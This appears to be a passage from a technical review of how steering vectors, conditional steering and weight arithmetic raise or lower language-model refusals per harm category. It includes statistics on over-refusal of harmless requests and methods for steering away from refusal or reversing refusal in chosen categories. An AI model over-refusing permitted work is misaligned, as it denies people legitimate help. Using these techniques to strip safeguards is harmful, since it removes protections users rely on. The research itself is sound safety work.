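Different vectors could have the same effect on whether a model refuses if they have a shared core that controls refusal. Suppose vectors have three coordinates, where the first determines whether the model refuses and the other two affect only the wording. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range on Gemma. Adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1, so both make refusal equally likely, and only the wording differs.

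Two further results support this account. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten top features for each set and steered with the average. Refusal and over-refusal again rose together, reaching 100% and 93% on Gemma with the hate-speech features, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. The shared connections that Cheng and colleagues traced also fit this account, although they compared ways of computing a vector rather than kinds of harm.

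The overlap is less informative about the strongest features, because the team compared lists of 1,000 features but steered with only ten. Most of the sets also share a pool of benign prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. GPT-4's labels for the features are also unreliable. It labeled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when shown crime prompts, but gave the same feature a label about transcribing attached media when shown CoCoNot prompts. The feature may have several meanings, or GPT-4 may have described whatever examples it saw.

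### What the steering test can and cannot detect

Joad and colleagues report one refusal rate for all the harmful prompts. If the hate-speech vector raised refusals of hateful prompts before it affected requests about fraud, the combined rate would not show it. They provide no table of refusal rates by steering direction and harm category, so readers can't calculate category precision from their results.

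Testing category control by adding refusal has a further problem. A hypothetical model with completely separate controls gives each prompt one score for violence and one for hate, and refuses if either is above 5.

| Prompt | Scores (violence, hate) | No steering | Hate score + 5 | Violence score − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless scene | (1, 1) | Answered | Refused | Answered |
| Violent scene | (7, 1) | Refused | Refused | Answered |
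| Hateful scene | (1, 7) | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Adding 5 to the hate score makes this model refuse everything, including the harmless scene. In a test like the one Joad and colleagues ran, the model would appear to have a single control. Subtracting 5 from the violence score shows that it has two, because the model then answers the violent scene but still refuses the hateful one.

A single shared control could explain the near-100% rates, but so could separate controls if the steering is too strong. The similarity between directions and the overlap between features are better evidence for a shared control. Experiments that remove directions instead of adding them suggest a common component alongside several others. A more decisive test would steer along each category's direction at moderate strengths, both towards and away from refusal, and report every category separately. Ghosh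 and colleagues' SafeSteer, which uses a vector for each harm category, comes closer to that design.

Steering can be more selective at moderate strengths. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes steering Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, towards refusing political questions. The model refused up to 72% of those questions, with a modest increase in refusals of general ones. Raising the strength to aim for 100% made it refuse most general questions too, so a test at only that strength would have missed the selectivity. But separating politics from ordinary requests is easier than separating violence from hate speech, because the model already tends to refuse both.

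### One direction, several kinds of harm

A refusal direction can affect how a model responds to a kind of harm that was absent from the data used to compute it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from general harmful and harmless instructions that excluded suicide and self-harm. They then examined how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts. Refusing to engage can be a safety failure here, since the person is usually seeking support rather than harmful instructions.

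A disclosure's position along the general direction predicted whether the model would refuse it. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4 Mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused post scores higher than a randomly chosen post that the model engaged with, so chance is 0.5.

They also tested whether the direction helps cause these refusals. Instructions written with clinicians reduced refusals and shifted the models' activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift in Phi-4 Mini while keeping the instructions, refusals of Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%. Random shifts of the same size did not have this effect. Cancelling the shift in Llama did not bring refusals back, so the causal evidence is stronger for Phi-4 Mini.

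In this experiment, suppressing refusal by itself made the models engage more often but did not reliably make their replies safer. In Phi-4 Mini, an automatic judge found at least one problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information, in 44.7% of the original replies, compared with 3.7% of replies with the clinicians' instructions and the refusal component restored.

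*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports results by category for a single general vector, the baseline for its weight-editing method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector raised refusals of crime prompts from 42.2% to 84.6%, of hateful prompts from 61.8% to 82.8%, and of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 25%. The paper also reports that the parts of the model most involved in refusal are largely the same for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content.

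A general vector can therefore change refusal in several categories of harm at once. Narrower vectors may still be possible, and a model trained with a separate refusal token for each category might have more distinct directions than these ordinary chat models.

### False refusals and the task

Reducing false refusals may require a different vector from the one that controls refusal of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied requests to perform a harmless task on sensitive text, such as labelling the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They computed two kinds of direction, both relative to benign requests that the model answered:

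- Harmful-refusal direction = mean(refused harmful requests) − mean(answered benign requests)
- Over-refusal direction = mean(refused benign requests) − mean(answered benign requests)

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, activations cluster mainly by task. A translation request that the model wrongly refuses lies among other translation requests, not among harmful ones. The silhouette score, which is 1 for fully separate clusters, peaked at 0.45 for tasks but only 0.17 for refused and answered requests within a task.

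They then asked how much of each set of task-specific directions a single direction could capture:

| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

A single direction summarises harmful refusals fairly well on all three models. It summarises over-refusals much worse only on Llama, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for task dependence is weaker on the other two models. The sample of over-refusals is also small. Only two of the five tasks in the original experiment produced any, 48 in total. An extended version with twelve tasks produced 233, but 155 of those came from prompts asking for keywords.

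Joad and colleagues found a sharper separation on Gemma 2 9B. In a check apart from the 11 sets, their direction for refusals of benign prompts had an average similarity of 0.10 to the harmful-refusal direction. On Gemma 3 4B, Maskey and colleagues found a similarity of 0.90. Different prompts and models may explain the gap, but the two kinds of refusal are not always separate. The results on suicidal disclosures also suggest this, since a direction built from harmful requests predicted refusals of people seeking help.

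The difference matters most for operators who want fewer false refusals. Steering Llama away from the shared direction removed more correct refusals than false ones. A version adapted to each task removed mostly false refusals, but it still removed many correct ones. A studio that corrects false refusals in dialogue writing may therefore have to check separately whether the model still refuses to translate the same script.

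Maskey and colleagues call the harmful-refusal direction universal, meaning that it holds across tasks. They did not compute separate directions for violence, hate speech or fraud.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make the strongest case for several refusal mechanisms. They start with a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Two requirements are that adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely and that intervening on it should leave replies to harmless prompts largely unchanged.

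They extended the search to sets of vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, requiring every combination of the following form to control refusal as well:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

These combinations form a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

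Vectors at right angles can still affect each other because later layers mix them. When the team intervened on one such vector, the other often became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the activations' similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this condition, and intervening on them together had a larger effect than intervening on any one alone. Combining them would probably have added little or nothing if they were all versions of the same mechanism.

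The results from Wollschläger and colleagues are good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, but the mechanisms may not correspond to different kinds of harm. They did not test whether any direction affected one harm category more than another. They also trained every direction on the same target replies, which they generated with an ordinary difference-in-means vector, and they note that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

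Cones are also compatible with the single control that Joad and colleagues describe. Every vector in a cone raises refusal by construction, so a model could have a five-dimensional cone and the only useful adjustment for an operator might still be how much the model refuses.

The two papers differ on whether a better vector can improve the balance between refusal and over-refusal. Joad and colleagues found much the same trade-off for all their directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, on XSTest, their trained vectors made models refuse more unsafe prompts than difference-in-means vectors did at the same level of over-refusal. This suggests that the trade-off depends partly on how researchers compute the vector. A method that can optimise for fewer false refusals could in principle optimise for category precision as well, though Wollschläger and colleagues did not try this.

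## Steering one harm category at a time

An operator who wants to change how a model handles one kind of harm can build a steering vector from examples of that harm, or apply a general refusal vector only to prompts that a detector flags. A category vector can be selective only if the model represents the categories differently enough, which is doubtful because they share a core of refusal features. The second method, conditional steering, avoids this problem because the detector selects the prompts, but the safety boundary is only as accurate as the detector.

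### SafeSteer's category vectors

SafeSteer, the method that Ghosh and colleagues designed with the crime-themed game in mind, doesn't try to make the model refuse. It steers towards harmless text, so that a game character can deflect a request and stay in the conversation. For each harm category c, the vector is

ω_c = mean(safe texts) − mean(unsafe texts in category c)

The activations come from the attention part of each layer and are averaged over all the tokens in a text. To steer the model, the operator adds a multiple of the vector at every token position, at the layer the vector came from. The paper calls this a change to the attention "weights", but the stored weights stay the same, so "weights" must refer to the attention output.

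The team tried several sets of safe texts. For CatQA, they used GPT-4's harmless rewrites, which stay on the same subject. For example, a question about using a Trojan for identity theft became one about protecting yourself from a Trojan. They also tried ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For BeaverTails, they used the dataset's own safe category, which isn't matched to any kind of harm.

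Some safe and unsafe texts produce nearly the same activations, perhaps because the model represents their shared subject more strongly than the harm. SafeSteer can prune these pairs by measuring the length of each pair's activation difference and keeping only the pairs above the median. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1), with lengths of 4, 3.2, 2 and 1.4. The median is 2.6, so pruning keeps (4, 0) and (3, 1). The steering vector is their average, (3.5, 0.5), whereas without pruning it would be the average of all four, (2, 1). Pruning changes the vector's direction but also makes it about 60% longer. At the same multiplier, the longer vector steers more strongly, so part of any gain from pruning may come from this added strength.

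GPT-4 judged whether each reply was safe. A reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scored helpfulness and coherence, usually between 0 and 4. These are the results on BeaverTails before and after steering:

| Model | Category | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Child abuse | 80.33% → 58% | 0.315 → 0.271 | 2.271 → 2.083 |
| Llama 2 7B | Terrorism and organised crime | 82.66% → 48% | 0.348 → 0.231 | 2.286 → 2.062 |
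| Llama 2 7B | Hate speech | 56.66% → 32% | 0.465 → 0.283 | 2.276 → 2.138 |
| Llama 3 8B | Child abuse | 80.1% → 0.67% | 0.366 → 0.633 | 2.439 → 1.948 |
| Llama 3 8B | Terrorism and organised crime | 85.33% → 3.33% | 0.511 → 0.596 | 2.531 → 1.988 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hate speech | 61.33% → 2.94% | 0.515 → 0.444 | 2.335 → 2.014 |

The method worked far better on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, though coherence fell by a third to a half of a point. Helpfulness rose in two of Llama 3's three categories, but it started from very low scores. These results are optimistic because they come from the best layer the team tried.

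A variant sorts the activations by whether the model's own reply was safe, instead of by the prompt's label. On terrorism prompts, it lowered Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers to 7.33% and raised helpfulness from 0.484 to 1.793, with a small gain in coherence. It did worse than the basic method on Llama 2, where 64% of the answers were still unsafe.

The CatQA results overstate the safety gain, because some of the steered replies are gibberish. With Alpaca instructions as the safe texts, Llama 2's unsafe answers about hate, harassment and violence fell from 80% to 0%, while with the matched rewrites they fell only to 65%. The paper prints four Llama 2 replies from the Alpaca version, and three of them are mostly "the", "of" and "and", which a safety judge has no reason to mark as unsafe. The problem doesn't show in the quality scores either, since average helpfulness in this category rose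 from 0.660 to 0.726.

Ghosh and colleagues also steered the chat version of Llama 2. With SafeSteer, 2.7% of its answers about crime were unsafe, compared with 14% under contrastive activation addition, an earlier method that takes its vectors from multiple-choice answers. The comparison gives no rate for the unsteered chat model, so it doesn't show how much SafeSteer helped. SafeSteer may add little on a newer chat model. It is meant to replace refusals with safe conversation, but when *ALTSTEER* tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal rates stayed within two points of the unsteered model's on all four sets of harmful prompts.

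### Effects outside the target category

Ghosh and colleagues tested each vector only on prompts from its own category. They didn't apply the hate speech vector to prompts about terrorism, or any vector to harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate category precision from their results. They base their claim of fine-grained control on how they built the vectors and didn't measure what else the vectors change.

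The formula gives a reason to expect side effects. On BeaverTails, every category uses the same safe texts, so their average cancels when one vector is subtracted from another:

ω_hate − ω_terrorism = mean(unsafe texts about terrorism) − mean(unsafe hateful texts)

Both vectors still contain the general difference between harmful and safe text. Steering with the hate speech vector should therefore make answers about terrorism safer too. That would suit an operator who wants less of everything harmful, but it would also soften the game studio's violent scenes.

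One of the paper's examples also suggests that steering one harm category can affect another. Asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the model steered with the hate speech vector advised fighting fairly. BeaverTails categorizes that question as hate speech, but the vector changed violent content. The paper also lists fictional storytelling among the patterns found when steering failed, and the studio needs the model to write fiction.

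Contrasting hate speech with other harmful text, instead of with safe text, would produce a vector with less of the common component. Conditional steering uses this kind of contrast, but to detect a category.

### Conditional steering with CAST

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that uses one vector to recognise a prompt and another to change the reply. It has four steps:

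1. Build a behaviour vector for refusal. The team combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 stock openings that either refuse ("Sorry, I can't") or comply ("Sure! Let me"), giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. They took the direction along which the activations varied most.
2. Build a condition vector in the same way from prompts inside and outside a category, averaging the activations over the whole prompt.
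3. Search for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the two groups of prompts.
4. Run the test once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt passes, add the behaviour vector at each step of the reply.

In symbols, with behaviour vector v, condition vector c and threshold θ:

x′ = x + fαv, where f = 1 if sim(x, proj_c x) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here proj_c x is the part of the activation x that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. If x is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. An activation of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, so the basic formula measures how closely x lines up with c in either direction. In practice, the team passes the projection through a function that compresses large values.

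Suitable thresholds differ greatly between models. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, and steering applied to prompts that scored below it. Another model, Zephyr, needed thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 to detect harmful prompts. An operator therefore has to repeat the search for every model, though most of the experiments took less than an hour to reproduce.

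For a general harmfulness condition, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired them with Alpaca instructions. They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from SorryBench and 500 new Alpaca instructions. Each table cell gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | Refusal vector with condition |
|---|---|---|---|
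| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |
| Average of all seven | 43.8% / 1.8% | 93.0% / 85.4% | 84.0% / 3.6% |

The condition lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9 points and prevented nearly all the false refusals. The refusal rates on harmful prompts are probably overstated in every column, because the team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that included "harm", "illegal" and "violence". A reply that complied with a harmful request could easily contain one of those words.

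### Rules for separate categories

To test narrower conditions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 1,200 ordinary instructions to fit five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three derogatory terms for others" in the hate speech version and "Write three actions for a heist" in the crime version. Similar sentence structure makes a condition vector less likely to capture style instead of subject. They also contrasted each category with the other four as well as with the original instructions, so the hate speech condition, for example, had to exclude crime planning.

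An operator can join the conditions with "or", so that the model refuses a prompt that meets either one. Llama 3.1 8B already refused crime planning and hate speech, and a rule covering legal and health questions made it refuse those too, while it still answered harmless requests. Adding "not" reverses the comparison, so the rule "if the prompt is not about health, refuse" limits a general model to health questions. Rules of this form also made the model refuse subjects that weren't used to build the vectors, such as gambling and malware, because anything outside the permitted category triggers a refusal.

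Lee and colleagues also removed refusal from a chosen category by reversing the sign of the behaviour vector. Rules that added refusal for one category and removed it for another were less effective, because the conditions could conflict.

Categories that are close in meaning are harder to separate. Restricting a model to a single category worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and the hate speech prompts differed more from those in the other categories. The experiment did not include violent fiction, which could easily be more similar to hate speech than any of the five categories tested.

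The test prompts also came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, and real requests vary more. The harmfulness condition has already failed on an unfamiliar subject. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that three models with CAST solved none of the problems on two maths tests, apparently because the condition misclassified maths as malicious requests. *ALTSTEER* reports a similar collapse on two models and shows that many maths questions fell on the wrong side of the threshold. In both comparisons, the condition was at fault, so a better refusal vector wouldn't have helped.

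### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

Sheng and colleagues replaced the threshold with a matrix, Δ, that computes a separate shift for each prompt:

x′ = x + λΔx

Δx should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones. The first condition can be met using the null space of the benign activations, meaning the directions in which those activations have no component. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. If Δ = MP for some matrix M, P maps benign activations to zero before M is applied.

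The team then chooses M to minimise

‖MPH − R‖ + β‖MP‖

The columns of H are activations from malicious prompts, and every column of R is the refusal direction. The second term keeps the matrix's entries small so that it doesn't fit noise in the data. A formula gives the solution directly, so the method needs no iterative training.

Suppose benign activations lie along the first axis, at points such as (2, 0) and (4, 0), and a malicious prompt has the activation (3, 2). P sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns the benign activations into (0, 0) and the malicious one into (0, 2). If r is (1, 3) and we ignore the penalty term, M must map (0, 2) to (1, 3). Benign prompts on the axis then get no shift. A prompt at (3, 1) gets (0.5, 1.5), which is half of r, and a benign prompt slightly off the axis, at (3, 0.4), gets a fifth of r. The unwanted shift therefore grows gradually with distance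 from the axis, whereas CAST adds the whole vector to a prompt that narrowly crosses its threshold.

Real benign activations have at least a small component in almost every direction, so the team treats a chosen percentage of the smallest components as zero. As a result, steering still shifts the activations of benign prompts a little.

The table below compares the methods. Each cell gives first the share of disguised harmful requests the model withstood, averaged over seven kinds of disguise, and then the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered. The Llama averages are recalculated from the seven results because the printed averages don't match them.

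| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% / 92.4% | 100% / 4.0% | 83% / 90.0% | 93% / 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 97.2% | 100% / 71.6% | 67% / 93.6% | 97% / 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% / 82.0% | 99% / 6.0% | 73% / 76.4% | 98% / 79.2% |

AlphaSteer protected the model almost as well as the always-on vector did, and the share of harmless questions the model answered was at most 3 percentage points lower than without steering.

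Sheng and colleagues separated malicious prompts from benign ones but didn't try single categories. The studio could adapt the method by putting violent fiction in the benign set and hate speech in the malicious set. P would then remove everything that hate speech has in common with permitted violence, and M would act only on the remainder. Joad and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the refusal directions for hate speech and crime. If a hateful activation were that similar to the permitted ones, the remainder would be √(1 − 0.92²), or 39% of its length. M would have to amplify that remainder more strongly to produce the same shift, which would also amplify any noise in it.

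### Steering towards an alternative

*ALTSTEER* uses a different test to decide whether to steer. It measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activation and the refusal direction at every layer, and steers if the average is above zero. This selects prompts that the model is already inclined to refuse. On BeaverTails, Llama 3.1 8B refused 74.9% of harmful prompts before steering and 73.8% after.

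The steering changes what follows the refusal. The team had the model answer the same harmful prompts in two styles, one a bare refusal and the other a refusal with a reason and a safe suggestion. The difference between the two averages gives an "alternative" vector. The team then subtracts the part of this vector that lies along the refusal direction, so that the two can be adjusted separately. Their strengths change as the reply grows:

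Refusal strength at token i = a(1 − √(i ÷ 512))

Alternative strength at token i = b(1 + √(i ÷ 512))

On Llama, the two strengths start at a = 1.5 and b = 1. The first falls to 0.75 by token 128 and 0 by token 512, while the second rises to 1.5 and then 2. As a result, the model first refuses and then makes a suggestion.

Across four sets of harmful prompts, the method raised the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%, and the share that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the proportion of alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18%. Together, these increases raised unsafe alternatives from about 2% to about 13% of all replies. Qwen2.5 7B already offered alternatives in 89.8% of cases, and the method slightly lowered its share of safe ones, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

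The same construction could help the gangster character refuse in character if the studio's writers replaced the explained refusals with deflections in the gangster's voice. However, the team tested only ordinary assistant replies, and a fictional voice might make unsafe material more likely to follow the refusal.

### Several safety directions at once

Reasoning models can produce harmful text in the chain of thought, before they reach an answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored both the chain of thought and the answer against 20 safety principles, including physical harm, discrimination and child safety. They then combined category vectors with conditional steering, using a unit-length difference-in-means vector for each principle that points from unsafe to safe activations. They add a vector only if the prompt's activation is closer to the unsafe average for that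 principle than to the safe one, by a set margin. If a prompt meets this test for several principles, they add all the corresponding vectors.

The team counted unsafe outputs on about 2,000 held-out prompts, before and after steering:

| Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
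| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |

The number of unsafe outputs also fell for all three models on prompts from four datasets that weren't used to build the vectors. But an output counts as unsafe if it seriously violates any principle, so the totals don't show whether the discrimination vector reduced discrimination without affecting other content.

Applying the vectors selectively reduced unsafe responses more than applying all 20 to every prompt. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the conditional version cut the unsafe rate from 60% to 15%, while the unconditional version cut it by only 5 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 40 and 25 points, respectively. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a very small test set.

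The total steering strength may explain much of the gap. If m vectors of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of s, their sum has length √(m + m(m − 1)s). With s at 0.8, three vectors add up to a length of 2.8 and twenty to a length of 18. Li, Hou and colleagues found that even raising the strength from 2 to 2.5 lost part of the benefit, so steering with all 20 vectors could fail simply because their sum is too strong.

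An operator can also set the mixture by hand or fit it to a person. Diaconescu (2026), in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, weights four directions for each user:

v_user = w₁v_toxicity + w₂v_identity attack + w₃v_profanity + w₄v_threat

The data come from PRISM, in which people with differing values rated replies from language models. One version sets a user's weights according to how strongly they disliked replies that scored high on each dimension. Another fits the weights to the user's choices between replies. The studio could set its own weights, with a large weight on identity attacks and almost none on profanity and threats.

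The evidence that personal weights help is weak. They shifted Llama 3.1 8B towards the user's preferred reply in 59.9% of 197 cases, compared with 54.3% for a single vector shared by everyone. Chance is 50%, and each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the difference between them could be noise, as Diaconescu acknowledges.

Diaconescu measured how far the toxicity scores of the model's replies were from those of the replies people preferred. With the shared vector at a strength of 0.3, this error fell by 51.6% on safe but sensitive prompts and by 32.5% on prompts near the boundary of harm, and it barely changed on benign ones. The error on benign prompts had little room to fall, because it was only 0.005 to begin with, against 0.031 on sensitive ones. This weakens Diaconescu's interpretation of the results as evidence of selectivity, as does the sample of just 25 prompts of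 each type. The overall improvement was statistically significant at a strength of 0.6 but not at 0.3.

Mixing directions makes the strength harder to set. When Diaconescu fitted the weights to users' choices, some weights were negative and the directions partly cancelled. The combined vectors averaged 0.059 in length, compared with 1.59 for the shared vector, and needed strengths of about 7.5 to 10. Too much of the shared vector ruined the text. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model, went from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2. Diaconescu didn't vary one weight at a time, so the thesis doesn't show whether turning down profanity would also turn down threats.

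### A conditional rule for the game studio

Take the invented refusal rates used earlier for the studio's model, and suppose the studio adopts the rule "if the prompt is about violence, steer away from refusal". Suppose also that steering lowers the refusal rate to 30% among the prompts that trigger the rule, whatever their category, since a general vector doesn't distinguish between them. In each category:

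New refusal rate = old rate − share of prompts that trigger the rule × (old rate − 30%)

*ALTSTEER* supplies plausible error rates for a detector, though for the easier task of telling harmful prompts from benign ones. On Llama, its test caught 77% of harmful prompts when it averaged over all layers and 90% when it used a single layer. The reported precision and accuracy imply false alarms on about 2% and 20% of benign prompts. If the studio's violence detector made errors at these rates, the results would be:

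| Category | Before | Detector with 77% caught, 2% false alarms | Detector with 90% caught, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (target) | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Hate speech | 94% | 93% | 81% |
| Fraud | 88% | 87% | 76% |
| Self-harm | 96% | 95% | 83% |
| Category precision | | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The steering vector is the same in both columns. If steering has about the same effect on every prompt that triggers the rule, category precision is roughly t ÷ (t + e), where t is the share of target prompts that trigger the rule and e is the average share in the other categories. This ratio doesn't depend on the vector, so raising it requires a better detector, and Alagharu and colleagues use trained probes to improve detection.

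False alarms will be more common on hateful prompts, because many of them are also violent. If half of hateful prompts triggered the violence rule, refusals of hate speech would fall from 94% to 62%. The studio can restrict the rule to prompts that are about violence and not hate speech. With a hate speech detector that catches 90% of hateful prompts, only 5% of hateful prompts would still trigger the rule, and refusals of hate speech would stay at 91%. If the new detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the violent scenes, refusals of violence would rise only slightly, from 36% to 39%.

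That calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. But a slur in gangster dialogue might get past the hate speech detector because the prompt reads as a violent scene. If the detector caught only 70% of the hateful prompts that had triggered the violence rule, the model would answer 16% of hateful prompts instead of 6%.

Under the rule, hate speech takes precedence when a threat contains an ethnic slur, so the model keeps its original tendency to refuse. But CAST tests only the prompt. If a player asks for an ordinary argument between two gangsters and the model adds a slur itself, the hate speech condition isn't met, so the studio would also have to check the finished dialogue.

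## Adding and subtracting safety in the model's weights

Unlike steering, which the operator has to keep applying, weight arithmetic changes the model once and adds no computation to each reply. But the operator can no longer choose when to apply the change. In the game studio's case, the same edited weights would handle both a gangster's threats and a player's question about saving the game.

### Task vectors

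Weight arithmetic starts from a task vector, the difference that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, listed in a fixed order. An operator adds a multiple of the vector to a model with the same layout:

θ′ = θ + λτ

Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. A positive λ makes a model better at the task, and a negative λ makes it worse. Adding several task vectors can improve several skills, but it can also weaken the model's safety. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied models that handle both images and text and found that the method depends on "weight disentanglement", which roughly means that each vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task and leaves other tasks alone.

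A safety vector comes from the same subtraction, applied to a safer and a less safe version of a model. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is 2.0 in the chat version and 1.2 in a less safe copy, so the safety vector is 0.8. The game studio fine-tunes the chat version on its scripts. Learning to write dialogue raises the weight by 0.5, but the training also erodes safety and lowers the weight by 0.4, half the safety vector. The weight ends up at 2.1 instead of 2.5.

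| λ | Edited weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | The lost safety is still missing |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | Half of it is back |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | The model has its new skill and its old safety |
| 1 | 2.9 | The edit overshoots by 0.4 |

In general, if fine-tuning has subtracted aδ from the weights, where δ is the safety vector, adding λδ leaves the model at θ_ideal − (a − λ)δ. The studio knows only that the weight is now 2.1, not the size of the two changes that produced it, so it has to find λ by testing both refusals and dialogue. In a model with one weight, an overshoot also distorts what the model learned about dialogue. But a real model has billions of weights, and the safety vector may lie mostly in directions that the dialogue training didn't use.

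### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the new training data are harmless. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) presented a repair called RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". The team fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on five ordinary datasets (general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and maths). They trained on each dataset twice, once with low-rank adapters and once by changing all the weights. They then added a safety vector at half strength, using one vector for all the adapters and another for all the fully fine-tuned models.

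The team reports that the share of harmful answers fell from 17.86% to 4.57%. The table below gives averages over the five datasets before and after the repair.

| Test set | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Original Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 33.6% → 13.2% | 22.2% → 4.7% | 2.2% |
| HarmfulQA | 18.2% → 5.9% | 10.6% → 1.5% | 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 29.7% → 10.3% | 16.5% → 3.6% | 1.5% |
| DangerousQA | 7.8% → 2.5% | 5.7% → 0.8% | 1.5% |

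The last two entries for full fine-tuning are averages of the individual results, because the printed averages don't match them.

The repair was nearly complete after full fine-tuning but not after adapter training. The adapter trained on code did worst, giving harmful answers to 46.4% of CatQA questions before the safety vector was added and 20.9% after. A variant of RESTA first sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and divides the rest by 0.7, which keeps the expected size of each change the same. This lowered the adapters' average rate of harmful answers on CatQA by about one more point and made little difference after full fine-tuning. Adding the safety vector reduced performance on the new tasks by about 2.4% for the adapters and about 0.5% for the fully fine-tuned models.

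The vector came from English questions, but it also reduced harmful answers in other languages. Fully fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 45.5% of CatQA's questions in Vietnamese before the repair and 24.1% after it. For adapters tested in Chinese, the rate fell from 55.1% to 37.8%. The original model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of the questions in Vietnamese and 15.3% in Chinese, so much of the damage remained. The paper's repaired results for full fine-tuning in Chinese are identical to those for adapters in Vietnamese, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

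It is less clear whether the vector works for new kinds of harm. The team built it from CatQA questions sampled across its harm categories. HarmfulQA sorts its questions by subject, such as history and culture or science and technology, rather than by kind of harm. The tests therefore show that the vector works on unfamiliar questions and subjects, but the team never left one kind of harm out when building the vector and then tested the vector on it.

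### Why a general safety vector gives little category control

A general vector suits a developer who wants to undo accidental damage. Training on code or scripts can weaken refusals of many kinds of harm, and one vector can restore them without the developer having to find out which ones weakened. But the studio wants to change only one category, and λ scales the change in every category at once.

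RESTA uses one general safety vector, as do the later methods Safety Arithmetic and LSSF. None of the three builds a separate vector for each harm category. To make one, the studio could fine-tune two copies of its model on the same scripts. Copy A would learn to refuse hateful scenes and write violent ones, while copy B would learn to refuse both. If the effects of training simply add up, then

τ_A = dialogue style + refusal of hate − refusal of violence

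τ_B = dialogue style + refusal of hate + refusal of violence

τ_A − τ_B = −2 × refusal of violence

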